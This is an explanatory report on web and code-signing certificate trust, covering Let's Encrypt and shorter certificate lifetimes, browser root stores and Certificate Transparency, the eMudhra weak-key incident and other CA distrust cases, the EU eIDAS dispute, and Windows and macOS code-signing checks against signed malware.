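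Sites will also have to prove control of their domains more often. Let's Encrypt can currently rely on a successful check for 30 days, but from February 2028 the limit will be seven hours. Some existing automation will also fail. For example, a program that renews every 60 days will let a 45-day certificate expire, leaving the site without a valid one for 15 days.

Early evidence suggests that automated sites cope well with short lifetimes. In 2019, 2.2% of the top-million sites with Let's Encrypt certificates were serving expired ones, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites. Owners who chose Let's Encrypt may already have been better organized, but the 90-day limit did not cause widespread lapses.

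The change will be harder for organizations with old equipment. Feisty Duck, a publisher of security books and newsletters, expects some of them to replace equipment that cannot use ACME, or to put another server in front of it to handle HTTPS. Others may set up private CAs for their internal systems. More frequent renewal also increases the load on the public logs that record new certificates, and some of those logs were already struggling.

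Browser makers are starting to include automation in their rules. *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) reports that ACME is central to Chrome's draft policy for CAs that issue quantum-resistant certificates. During the transition, a site may need up to four certificates at once, which would be impractical to manage by hand.

### Phishing sites with valid certificates

The most common complaint about Let's Encrypt is that criminals use its certificates for phishing, in which a fake site tricks visitors into giving away passwords or card numbers. Suppose a swindler registers heronbooks-orders.example and copies the bookshop's pages. The swindler controls the new domain, so Certbot obtains a certificate for it as usual. The certificate is correct, because it confirms only that its holder controls heronbooks-orders.example. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used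 HTTPS by 2019, many of them with Let's Encrypt certificates.

Some critics wanted CAs to refuse such sites. Let's Encrypt once checked Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing a certificate, but stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that a CA is badly placed to police content because it does not monitor what a site publishes, and a harmless page can become fraudulent the day after the certificate arrives. A CA can also act against only a whole domain. If one advertisement on a major news site contained malware, revoking the certificate would affect every page. Browsers and search engines see much more of a site's content and can warn about a single page.

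The argument about whole domains is strong, but shorter certificate lifetimes have weakened the argument about timing. A CA that renews a site's certificate every month can refuse at any renewal if others have identified the site as fraudulent. But a monthly check would come too late to stop a fraud that lasts a few days.

CAs had long sold certificates with stricter checks as a way to protect visitors. Before issuing one, staff examine an organization's registration documents as well as its control of the domain, but a company with genuine documents can still be dishonest. Research also found that users did not notice or understand the difference, and by 2019 Chrome, Firefox and Safari had dropped or were about to drop the special display for such certificates.

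Few users understood the padlock, and phishing sites with valid certificates displayed it too. As HTTPS became normal, the padlock also stopped distinguishing one site from another. In September 2023, Chrome replaced it with a neutral icon that opens the site's settings, but kept the "Not secure" label for HTTP pages.

### Dependence on one issuer

Much of the web now depends on one nonprofit for its certificates. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) attributes about 56% of certificates issued in mid-2026 to Let's Encrypt and about 14% to each of the next two issuers. Counting newly issued certificates favors CAs whose certificates have short lifetimes, because their customers renew more often. But Let's Encrypt also had 58% of active domain names in January 2019, so frequent renewals don't fully explain its large share.

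A short outage at Let's Encrypt usually does little harm, because sites renew well before their certificates expire. On October 20, 2026, for example, an unusual number of domain checks failed, an incident that Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt* (2026) lists as minor. Shorter certificate lifetimes make sites more vulnerable to a long outage. A site that renews a 90-day certificate at day 60 can wait 30 days for the service to recover. The margin is 15 days for a 45-day certificate renewed at day 30, and only two days for a six-day certificate renewed two-thirds of the way through.

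The CA's mistakes can also affect many sites at once. In January 2022, Let's Encrypt had to revoke about two million certificates because of an error in how it checked domains. It then developed an extension to ACME that lets a CA tell a site's software to renew early. Software that supports the extension can replace a certificate before the CA revokes it, so visitors don't see a warning.

ISRG is a US organization and follows US sanctions, so it refuses people and entities on a Treasury Department list and restricts its service for some governments. In 2019 it still served the vast majority of people in every country and was one of the few CAs that issued certificates for Iranian domains. But if sanctions became stricter, a site that lost access to Let's Encrypt and could find no other issuer would face Chrome's warnings even if its operator was willing to comply.

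Let's Encrypt in turn depends on donors. In the first ten months of 2025, sponsorships provided 40% of ISRG's income, grants 24% and contributions 23%. Let's Encrypt lists Google Chrome, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among its top sponsors. Google therefore helps pay for the free certificates that make Chrome's demand for HTTPS reasonable, and it also runs its own CA.

ACME makes this dependence less serious. It is an open standard, so a site can often switch to another CA by changing a few settings. But no failure has yet tested whether the other CAs could replace more than half of the web's certificates in the few weeks before they expired.

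## How browsers stop trusting a certificate authority

Browser makers check the certificate authorities (CAs) that check websites. A CA removed from a major root store can no longer sell certificates that most visitors' browsers accept, so removal usually ends its web certificate business.

### Who decides on a root store

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which certificate authorities (CAs) to include in their own root stores, and each publishes a policy that those CAs must follow. An applicant submits its root certificates, its written procedures and reports from outside auditors. Mozilla also invites public comment. When the Indian company eMudhra applied with four roots in 2018, *Request to Include emSign Root CA* (Thayer, 2018) linked to public copies of the company's self-assessment and procedures.

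The policies share many rules, which come from the CA/Browser Forum, the group that also set the schedule for shorter certificate lifetimes. The Forum's baseline requirements specify how a CA must check that an applicant controls a domain, protect its own keys and revoke faulty certificates. A change needs the support of two-thirds of the voting CAs and more than half of the voting browser makers and other software companies. But only the company that runs a root store can remove a CA from it, and that company can add its own rules without a vote.

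The baseline rules can burden sites that have done nothing wrong. In the summer of 2026 HARICA, a Greek CA, issued certificates that violated its own written policy, and the rules gave it five calendar days to revoke them. *Information on HARICA Incidents*, a notice from the Czech academic network CESNET, told administrators to replace their certificates as soon as possible. HARICA then found a second violation, so some administrators had to replace their certificates twice.

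Several of Chrome's additional rules concern intermediate CAs. A CA normally keeps its root key offline and uses it to sign certificates for intermediate CAs, whose keys then sign website certificates day to day. Anyone who obtains an intermediate's key can usually issue a certificate for any website, so Chrome requires CAs to list each new intermediate in a shared public database within seven days. In 2024 eMudhra took 74 days, and according to its report on Mozilla's public incident tracker, the lapse was discovered only when Chrome reviewed its records in November 2025. A CA also needs Chrome's approval before it extends trust to certain CAs run by another company. In *SECOM*, a 2026 entry in the same tracker, the Japanese CA SECOM admits that it failed to get this approval.

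Chrome is also restricting each root to website certificates. It scheduled three DigiCert roots for removal on July 1, 2026 because they had also issued certificates for other purposes, such as signing software. Website certificates issued before that date remain valid until they expire. The same principle affects companies that use public certificates to identify both a server and the computers connecting to it. Encryption Consulting's *Understanding Chrome's Root Program Policy v1.8* explains that these companies will have to use a private CA to identify the connecting computers, because new website certificates may no longer support this use from March 15, 2027.

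### Public logs of certificates

These rules would be hard to enforce if nobody could see what a CA issued. A CA could once give an impostor a certificate for a bank's domain without the bank ever finding out. After the DigiNotar attack of 2011, Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs that record certificates. If the invented bookshop heronbooks.example orders a certificate, CT works as follows:

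1. The CA sends a preliminary version of the certificate to several logs, which different organizations run.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp. This is a signed promise to record the certificate, with the date and time at which the log received it.
3. The CA includes the timestamps in the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the bookshop.
4. Each log adds the certificate to a tree of hashes, in which every entry affects a single hash at the top. If a log's operator later alters or deletes an entry, outsiders who saved the earlier top hash can prove it.
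5. When a visitor opens the site, the browser looks for valid timestamps from enough logs that it recognizes. If they are missing, it rejects the certificate, even if every signature in the chain is correct.
6. The bookshop, or a monitoring service that it uses, searches the logs for its domain. If it finds a certificate that it never ordered, it can ask the CA to revoke it.

Chrome, Firefox and Safari all require Certificate Transparency (CT). Helme (2026) points out in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that CT detects false certificates but does not prevent them. A false certificate with proper timestamps works until somebody notices it.

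The timestamps also let a browser retire a CA gradually. Mozilla tried a cruder method in 2015 with CNNIC, a Chinese CA. It stopped trusting certificates with a start date of April 1, 2015 or later, and SecurityWeek reported that it also required CNNIC to hand over a list of all its valid certificates. A CA writes the start date itself, so without a list it could backdate new certificates to get around the ban. With CT, the date comes from the logs, which the CA usually does not control. Chrome can therefore apply a simple rule to a distrusted CA:

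accept the certificate only if its earliest log timestamp is no later than the cut-off date.

Existing sites keep working, but they have to get their next certificate from a different certificate authority (CA). Chrome used this method in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with a cut-off on July 31. Google told site owners that they could postpone the switch by getting a new certificate from their current CA before that date, but that they would eventually have to change CAs.

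### eMudhra's eight weak keys

On October 17, 2026, a researcher who called himself Wayne reported that he had the private keys of eight eMudhra intermediates. Six could issue website certificates, and two could issue certificates for signing software. As proof, he signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key. Jackson (2026) published the signatures in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* so that anyone could check them against the public certificates.

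Wayne had not needed to break into anything, because the private keys could be guessed. They were elliptic-curve keys, in which the private key is a number *d* and the public key is *d* × *G*, where *G* is a fixed point on a curve that everybody uses. Calculating the public key from *d* is easy. Calculating *d* from the public key is impractical if *d* is a random 384-bit number, as it should have been here, because there are about 10¹¹⁵ possibilities. But all eight of eMudhra's numbers were below 256, and one was 4. Helme calculated 1 × *G*, 2 × *G*, 3 × *G* and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate, and recovered all eight private keys on a laptop in less than a second. Ordinary checks of the certificates would have found nothing wrong, since a public key made from the number 4 is a valid point on the curve.

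Hanno Böck nearly found the problem much earlier. In *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (2026), Böck recounts that in November 2025 a user of badkeys, Böck's tool for finding insecure keys, suggested that the tool check for small private numbers. Böck had already generated keys for values up to 16, but looked for a more elegant method instead of adding them to the tool's blocklist. If those keys had been on the blocklist, Böck's regular scan of CA certificates would have found one of the eMudhra keys.

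Chrome and Firefox responded within hours:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 17, 18:05 UTC | Chrome receives the report |
| October 17, by 19:45 UTC | Chrome blocks the six website intermediates |
| October 17, 22:59 UTC | Mozilla finishes blocking the certificates in Firefox |
| October 18 | eMudhra revokes the eight certificates |
| October 19 | Apple blocks the certificates |
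| October 20 | Microsoft blocks the certificates; Mozilla removes their root from its list |
| October 22 | eMudhra announces its exit from web certificates |
| November 16 | Cut-off for new certificates from eMudhra's remaining root in Chrome |

Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) and Mithun MK's *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup* give the times for Chrome. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla received its own report at 20:06, so it took just under three hours to block the certificates. Both companies used lists of blocked certificates that their browsers download in the background, without an update or restart.

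Chrome's list identified keys rather than particular certificates. Another CA, Sectigo, had signed certificates for the same eight keys in May 2025, so software that trusted Sectigo's root would accept those keys too. Blocking only eMudhra's own certificates would have left the keys trusted through Sectigo. Sectigo revoked its certificates for these keys the day after eMudhra did.

eMudhra traced the keys to a key generation ceremony, the formal procedure in which a CA creates its keys, on April 30, 2025. Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*, reports the company's explanation that an error produced a second, weak set of keys, which it then published in place of the intended ones. There may have been an early sign. In June 2025, eMudhra reported to Mozilla that it had signed revocation lists for some new intermediates with keys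 that did not match their certificates. If these were the same intermediates, the mismatch would fit the company's later account of two sets of keys.

The keys were exposed for about 17 months, and nobody can know who else worked them out. But the logs contained no website certificates from these intermediates, so any forged one would have lacked the logs' timestamps, and Chrome would have rejected it by default. CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, reported seeing no malicious use.

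On October 22, eMudhra (2026) announced that it would "voluntarily withdraw" from web certificates. IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026) reports that the business made up about 1% of the company's revenue. The chairman, V. Srinivasan, blamed the exit on rising compliance costs and competition from free certificates, and considered the scrutiny out of proportion. Investors seem to have taken the affair more seriously, since eMudhra's shares fell 40% in the two days after the disclosure. The company offered customers free replacement certificates through partners, according to EconoTimes' *eMudhra Board Decides to Exit SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Weak Keys* (2026).

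Chrome still trusted another eMudhra root, G1, and eMudhra's promise to stop selling certificates did not make its other keys safe. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that eMudhra had not convincingly ruled out further danger when questioned about how it handled keys. Chrome therefore decided to accept only G1 certificates timestamped by the end of November 16. New certificates may last no more than 200 days, so the last ones Chrome accepts from G1 will expire in early June 2027.

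Mozilla set the same cut-off, and Microsoft planned to remove G1 from its Edge browser on the same day (*The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026)). By then eMudhra had revoked eight more intermediates, which used a different type of key.

### Software that doesn't follow the browsers' lists

Much of the software that connects over HTTPS is not a browser. Examples include curl, which downloads files, git, which fetches source code, and programs written in languages such as Python, Go and Java. Helme explains that, by default, most such software trusts a list of roots stored on the computer and checks neither revocation nor CT. Neither the blocks in Chrome and Firefox nor eMudhra's own revocation protected it. An attacker who forged a certificate for a download site and intercepted the connection could have sent malicious code to an installer or a company's build server.

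The repair took longer here because many separate projects had to release new versions, and users then had to install them. By around October 20, fixes were out for Go, Ubuntu and Python's main certificate list, among others, while Node.js was still working on one. Apple had blocked the certificates in macOS itself, but the copy of curl that comes with macOS reads a separate file of roots. Apple corrected this on November 9, more than three weeks after Wayne's report.

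Some of this software can only trust or distrust a whole root, so its maintainers had a harder choice. Jackson told expert users how to remove both eMudhra's root and the old Sectigo root that had vouched for the same keys. This closes both routes, but it can cut off legitimate sites whose certificates depend on those roots. Mozilla accepted similar disruption when it removed the eMudhra root from the list that many other projects copy. It warned that people using software other than Firefox would lose access to some servers until the operators replaced their certificates.

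### Symantec and Entrust

eMudhra was a small issuer, and none of the eight weak intermediates had issued a website certificate. Symantec was one of the largest CAs in the world when Google proposed in March 2017 to withdraw trust from it. Google's complaint was that Symantec had not properly supervised other companies that issued certificates in its name. Google believed that at least 30,000 certificates were suspect, while Symantec acknowledged 127. After months of public argument, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018. Symantec had meanwhile sold the business to another CA, DigiCert, which issued replacements. Even so, Mozilla postponed its own final step in October 2018 because more than 1% of the top million sites had still not switched.

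In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, although there was no known compromise of Entrust's keys. Google cited years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. That spring, Entrust had been slow to revoke thousands of certificates that violated the rules on format. Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates after November 11. Existing ones worked until they expired, so site owners could switch at an ordinary renewal. Entrust later sold its public certificate business to Sectigo. *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* shows Mozilla preparing to withdraw website trust from two former Entrust roots, now under Sectigo's name.

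| Case | Main grounds | Notice before Chrome's first cut-off | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec | Poor supervision of partners | 13 months from first proposal | Rejected in two stages |
| Entrust | Repeated compliance failures | Four and a half months | Valid until expiry |
| eMudhra, weak intermediates | Keys that anyone could compute | None | No website certificates issued |
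| eMudhra, remaining root | Unanswered questions about key handling | Less than four weeks | Valid until expiry |

Browsers gave the least notice when an attacker could have done damage immediately, and the most when distrusting the authority would have broken the most sites. Later removals were easier because browsers could use timestamps from Certificate Transparency (CT) logs to reject only newly issued certificates. Chrome did not require CT for all new certificates until 2018, so it could not rely on log timestamps for every Symantec certificate and instead rejected certificates that sites were still using.

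### Chrome's deadline for P-256 keys

Browser makers also remove CA keys for reasons unrelated to a CA's conduct. For example, Google announced on December 3, 2026, that Chrome would stop trusting CAs' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027. This time existing certificates are not exempt, so affected sites have 102 days from the announcement to replace theirs.

The announcement cites "increased urgency" in the move to quantum-resistant cryptography but does not name a specific weakness in P-256. It also encourages, but does not require, site owners to stop using P-256 for their own servers' keys and to adopt a quantum-resistant method of agreeing on encryption keys, as protection against "emerging attacks". For the replacement CA keys, it recommends the US government standard CNSA 1.0, which calls for the larger P-384 curve where a CA uses elliptic curves. eMudhra's weak keys were on P-384, so a stronger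 curve would not have prevented that failure.

### What a rejected CA can do

When a CA breaks a rule, browser makers require it to explain the failure in a public tracker, where competitors, researchers and browser staff can question it. eMudhra's entry, Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), is an example. Old entries remain searchable, so a CA's record can count against it years later. *Entrust considered harmful* uses them to review Entrust's past incidents. In one, Entrust failed to revoke a Netgear certificate within the required 24 hours, although Netgear had shipped the certificate's private key inside customers' devices.

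CAs also have some say in the rules. Chrome Root Program's *CA/Browser Forum F2F 64* (2025) reports that 19 CA owners sent 98 comments on a draft policy, and that Chrome revised the draft and consulted them again. Eight owners then sent 21 more comments, which led to further changes. In 2026 Mozilla required CAs to answer a survey on its draft rules and promised to publish the answers.

The browser company that accuses a CA of breaking the rules also wrote some of them and decides the penalty. No independent body hears appeals. A CA can argue its case in public, try to persuade the same staff to reconsider, or start again with new keys. It could go to court, but it might lose most of its customers before a judge ruled. Customers who must replace their certificates have no say in the decision. However, a company's administrator can set Chrome to keep trusting a removed root on the company's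 own computers.

A CA might still survive a mistaken decision by one browser maker if the others kept trusting it, but browser makers often act together because they read the same incident reports and apply the same baseline requirements. Once Chrome rejects a CA, most public websites that use it must find another anyway, so a second browser can reject it without breaking many more sites. The first browser maker to act also takes most of the blame for any disruption, and one that holds back leaves its users exposed to a danger that others have removed. A decision by the maker of the largest browser can therefore settle the matter for the whole market, even without a secret agreement. Google's own CA could also gain customers when Chrome removes a competitor.

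### National authorities and the EU dispute

The objection to this power is stronger when the CA answers to a government, because a foreign company can then in effect decide which websites a state authority may vouch for. In 2014, India's National Informatics Centre, which issued certificates under the country's state authority, produced false certificates for Google and Yahoo domains. Google blocked them, and DigiCert (2014) reported that Google also announced it would limit its trust in the Indian roots to seven domains.

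Browser makers reply that a national CA can usually vouch for any website to users in any country, unless a browser limits it, and that users abroad cannot hold the CA's government to account. They also doubt that national regulators will always find out enough. In the Indian case, the state authority reported that its investigation had found only four false certificates. Google's *maintaining digital certificate security* (2014) responded that the company knew of others and could only conclude that the extent of the breach was unknown.

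All four major root stores belong to American organizations, which makes some governments suspicious. The cases do not show a simple national bias, since Symantec and Entrust were also American. But a government may reasonably object to this arrangement even if the decisions are fair, because its citizens cannot vote out the people who make them.

The European Union tried to limit browsers' control over which CAs they trust. Its 2024 revision of the eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification, requires browsers to recognize "qualified" website certificates from CAs that member states supervise, and to show users the verified identity of the site's owner. Supporters wanted people to know which company they were dealing with, and Europe to depend less on foreign browser makers. Mozilla campaigned against the draft, and several hundred researchers signed an open letter opposing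 it. Both feared that a government could approve a CA that helped it intercept traffic, and that browsers would be unable to impose stricter rules on that CA or remove it.

The final text partly addressed the objection. Its preamble says the duty does not affect browser makers' freedom to protect web traffic with the technology they consider most appropriate. They may also take precautionary measures against particular certificates if they have substantiated security concerns. They must then tell the European Commission and the national supervisor what they did. If the supervisor investigates and lets the certificate keep its qualified status, it asks the browser maker to lift the measures.

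This is closer to an appeal than anything in the browsers' own procedures, and it still lets a browser act first. Speed matters in cases like eMudhra's, where Chrome blocked the website intermediates within 100 minutes of the report, while CERT-In's public warning came on October 21 (Kumar, 2026, *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates*). The harder test would be a case like Entrust's, where a browser maker has lost confidence in a CA after years of smaller failures but cannot point to a particular certificate that endangers users.

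## Code signing on Windows and macOS

A downloaded program can do far more harm than a web page, because it can read the user's files and keep running after the browser closes. Windows and macOS both check it before it first opens, starting with the publisher's signature. Windows then checks whether other people have already run the program without trouble, while macOS checks for proof that Apple has scanned it for malware.

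### Windows: signature and reputation

Windows programs use a signature format called Authenticode. A publisher proves its identity to a commercial certificate authority (CA) to get a code signing certificate. Each program the publisher signs contains the signature and the certificate.

When a user opens a downloaded program, a Windows component called SmartScreen checks whether the publisher's certificate is known and trusted, according to Microsoft's *SmartScreen reputation*. It also checks whether people have already downloaded this exact file, identified by its hash, without signs of malicious behavior. If the program is unknown, the user sees a warning. For an unsigned program, the warning reads "Windows protected your PC", and the user has to choose "Run anyway" to continue. For a signed one, the warning includes the publisher's verified name.

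Microsoft gives no exact threshold for a good reputation, but says it can take several weeks and hundreds of clean installs. Every new version of a program has a new hash, so an unsigned program has no reputation after each update. A signed program can benefit from the reputation of its publisher's certificate. This gives honest publishers a reason to sign even though Windows doesn't require it.

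Publishers could once pay for a certificate that gave their programs a good reputation with SmartScreen from the start. *Microsoft SmartScreen & Extended Validation (EV) Code Signing Certificates* (Haber, 2012) announced these certificates, which required stricter identity checks. *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (text/plain, 2024) dates the end of this privilege to about 2019. Microsoft tells developers that avoiding warnings is no longer a reason to pay extra for such a certificate.

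Some Windows 11 computers also have Smart App Control, which blocks unsigned programs outright unless they have a good reputation. It checks every executable file, including those that didn't come from the internet.

### Windows drivers

Windows is stricter with drivers, the software that operates devices such as printers and graphics cards. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where malicious code can switch off the computer's defenses. Since Windows Vista, 64-bit versions of Windows have refused to load unsigned kernel drivers.

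At first, driver makers could get a suitable certificate from a commercial CA under a scheme called cross-signing. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) explains that this did not assure that a driver was safe or compatible. Makers also had to protect their own keys, and thieves stole some of them.

In April 2015, Microsoft (2015) announced that Windows 10 would load new kernel drivers only if Microsoft had signed them. The industry wasn't ready, so Microsoft didn't enforce the rule until the following year, and then only on fresh installations with Secure Boot, a feature that checks the software a computer starts with (Microsoft, 2016). Drivers with certificates issued before July 29, 2015 continued to load.

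That exception lasted more than a decade. Since the April 2026 update, current versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 have by default trusted only drivers that Microsoft has certified and a list of reputable older ones. To certify a driver, Microsoft checks the maker's identity, scans the driver for malware and requires test results showing that it works with Windows.

Each computer starts in an evaluation mode that records violations but blocks nothing. Enforcement begins after 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on a server) without loading a forbidden driver. If such a driver loads, the count starts again, so a computer that regularly uses an old driver may never reach enforcement. This avoids disabling someone's equipment, but it leaves that computer less protected. Once enforcement begins, the user can't exempt individual drivers. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*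 describes how to turn off the whole policy, which involves disabling Secure Boot and deleting protected files.

### macOS: notarization and Gatekeeper

Apple issues code signing certificates itself, under the name Developer ID. It also expects developers to have each program notarized before they distribute it outside the App Store. The developer uploads the program, and Apple's service automatically scans it for malware and issues an electronic ticket if it finds none. The developer must also turn on the "hardened runtime", which limits what the program can do, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Notarization* (2021) explains.

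When someone opens a downloaded program for the first time, a part of macOS called Gatekeeper works as follows:

1. It checks the Developer ID signature, which shows who the developer is and whether anyone has altered the program.
2. It asks Apple's servers whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate.
3. It looks for the notarization ticket, either attached to the program or on Apple's servers.
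4. If everything is in order, it asks the user to confirm that they want to open a program from the internet.
5. If the signature or ticket is missing, it refuses to open the program.

The user can still override a block caused by a missing signature or ticket. Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* directs the user to the Privacy & Security page of System Settings, where an "Open Anyway" button appears after a failed attempt to open the app. Companies can remove this option on computers they manage.

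Apple tightened the rules in stages. Gatekeeper arrived in 2012 and originally checked only the signature. Notarization followed in 2018 as an option, and macOS Catalina made it a default requirement in 2019. Until 2024, users could still bypass the checks easily by Control-clicking the program and choosing "Open". macOS Sequoia removed this shortcut for programs without a proper signature or ticket, as 9to5Mac reported. iDownloadBlog defended the change, arguing that malware victims were being told to use the shortcut. Criminals can describe the longer route too, but its extra steps give victims more chances to become suspicious. Users need to take those steps only once for each program.

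### Stolen keys and false identities

The first systematic study of signed Windows malware was *Certified Malware* by Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș (2017). The researchers started with antivirus reports from computers running Symantec's products, which included about a million detected files with a named signer. They removed adware and other merely unwanted programs, and counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus engines flagged it. Of the 325 files left, 189 had correct signatures, made with 111 different certificates.

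Kim and colleagues judged that the keys of 72 certificates had probably been stolen. Certificate authorities had apparently issued another 27 directly to malware makers, mostly under the names of real companies that had nothing to do with software, such as a Korean delivery service. Of the eight publishers that answered the researchers' emails about stolen keys, five had not known about the abuse. Because the study defined malware strictly, these counts show how criminals got signatures, but not how common signed malware was.

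The study also found that even an invalid signature could help malware avoid detection. The researchers copied signatures from other files onto five known ransomware programs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment. The signatures didn't match the programs, and Windows treated such files as unsigned. Yet 34 antivirus products that had detected the originals each missed at least one altered copy.

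Ordinary publishers used to be able to keep a signing key as a file on a computer, where an intruder could copy it. In response to key theft, the industry has required them since June 1, 2023 to keep the key in certified hardware, such as a USB token or a cloud provider's equivalent, as Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022) explains. An intruder can't easily copy a key out of such hardware, but someone who controls the publisher's computer may still be able to use the key to sign malware. The rule also doesn't stop criminals from obtaining certificates under false names.

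A much larger study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.33 million signed malware files collected up to October 2024. Most of the signatures were invalid, but 228,206 files were signed with a total of 11,797 certificates from public CAs. About 91,000 of those files still passed Microsoft's signature check when the researchers tested them. The researchers counted a file as malware if as few as three antivirus engines flagged it, so the totals aren't comparable with those from 2017. The study also doesn't establish which method of abuse is most common, because they could identify the cause for fewer than 5% of the certificates.

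It does show how criminals get repeat certificates after a CA has caught them. One applicant replaced the capital I in "SOLUTIONS" with a lowercase L, so the name looked almost the same to a person but was different to a computer. In another case, the CA Sectigo revoked two certificates that had been used to sign malware, and the attacker then obtained 16 more from Sectigo under fake identities.

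Zhao and colleagues found unusually little abuse of certificates from Microsoft, and suggested that Microsoft might be very effective at preventing it. But from May 2025, a criminal group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest obtained more than a thousand certificates from Microsoft's signing service. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) concludes that the group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the checks. Other criminals paid the group thousands of dollars to sign their malware. One customer used search advertisements to distribute fake Microsoft Teams installers that gave attackers remote access to victims' computers, and in some cases ransomware followed.

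In May 2026 Microsoft unsealed a lawsuit against the group, seized its website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group then tried to move its customers to another signing service. The high price suggests that the checks obstruct unsigned malware, since criminals would otherwise have little reason to pay, but it doesn't show how many attacks the checks prevent.

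### Tracing the publisher and judging the program

A signature makes a publisher traceable if the identity in the certificate is real. An honest company has a reputation to protect, and its customers can find it if something goes wrong. If the identity was stolen, the signature leads investigators to the person or company it was stolen from. Even a signature with a real identity doesn't establish whether the program is safe.

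Scanning and reputation judge the program, and they can do so without knowing who wrote it. They have different weaknesses:

| Check | What a pass shows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Who signed the file, and that it hasn't changed since | A criminal uses a stolen key or identity |
| SmartScreen reputation | Others have used the file or publisher without signs of harm | A stolen certificate may have a good reputation, while an honest new program has none |
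| Apple's notarization | An automated scan found no known malware | The scan doesn't recognize new malware |
| Windows driver certification | Microsoft knows the maker, found no malware and has seen test results | An honest driver has a flaw that attackers can use |

The checks work better together. SmartScreen can link bad behavior to a certificate and treat everything else signed with it as suspect. Apple can revoke the certificate of a developer whose program turns out to be malicious.

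### Why revocation is difficult

If a website's key is stolen, its owner can install a new certificate on the server, and visitors receive it on their next visit. But copies of a signed program are already on users' computers and contain the old signature.

Expiry doesn't solve the problem either. Publishers usually add a trusted timestamp so that a program keeps passing the check after their certificate expires. An independent service signs the program's hash together with the current time, which proves that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. Windows then accepts the signature indefinitely, even if the program is malware.

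The CA can revoke the certificate, but it has to choose a date from which the revocation applies. Windows continues to accept signatures timestamped before that date. Suppose a company gets a certificate in January and releases version 1 of its program in February. A thief copies the key and signs malware on April 10. The company releases version 2 in May, and the CA learns of the theft in June.

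| Revocation applies from | Version 1 (February) | Malware (April 10) | Version 2 (May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June, when the CA finds out | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| April 10, when the thief signed the malware | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| January, when the certificate began | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

The middle choice is best here, but the CA can make it only if it knows about the earliest malware. Even then, the company has to sign version 2 again and get the new copy to its users. This happened to the chip company Realtek, whose stolen key was used to sign Stuxnet, the malware found in 2010 that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program. The CA dated the revocation to the day the malware was signed, which also invalidated the programs Realtek itself had signed after that day.

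CAs often set the revocation date too late. Among 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed timestamped malware, Zhao and colleagues found 322 with a revocation date after the first abuse, which left 2,792 malicious files valid. But most abused certificates are never revoked. In the study, only 17.6% of the certificates that had signed malware were revoked, compared with 24% in the much smaller 2017 sample.

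Part of the reason abused certificates go unrevoked is technical. Windows expects the list of revoked certificates to come from the intermediate CA that issued them. Once that intermediate's own certificate has expired, the CA may have had to destroy its key, and then it can't sign a new list. Zhao and colleagues call the affected certificates "ghost certificates". They found 3,789 that met the conditions, 39% of the unrevoked abused certificates. A major CA confirmed that this was why it could not revoke one of them.

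Code signing also has no equivalent of the public logs that browsers require for web certificates, so the Korean delivery company could not search one to learn that a certificate named it as a software publisher.

Shorter certificate lifetimes help somewhat. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025), which Microsoft proposed, cut the maximum from 39 months to 460 days on March 1, 2026. Fox Tempest's certificates lasted only 72 hours, but a timestamp made within that period kept a signature valid after the certificate expired. Short lifetimes help because a CA can revoke the whole certificate and invalidate at most a few days of legitimate signatures.

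### Costs for small developers

An ordinary one-year code signing certificate from DigiCert cost $539 when Zhao and colleagues compared prices. The hardware rule added the cost of a token, which is also awkward for projects that build and sign their programs automatically on remote servers. Apple charges $99 a year for its developer program, which includes certificates and notarization. *Notarization for macOS 10.14.5+*, a guide on the Free Pascal wiki by and for open-source programmers, calls signing without notarizing "a totally pointless exercise" outside the App Store.

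Microsoft offers the cloud signing service that Fox Tempest abused, now called Artifact Signing. According to Microsoft's *Code signing options*, it costs about $10 a month, there is no token to buy, and the identity check takes a few business days. The nonprofit SignPath Foundation signs Windows programs for open-source projects for free. It lists itself as the publisher, so users can trace a program to the foundation instead of to a volunteer who may not want to publish a legal name. Apple waives its fee for eligible nonprofits, schools and government bodies, but not for individual hobbyists.

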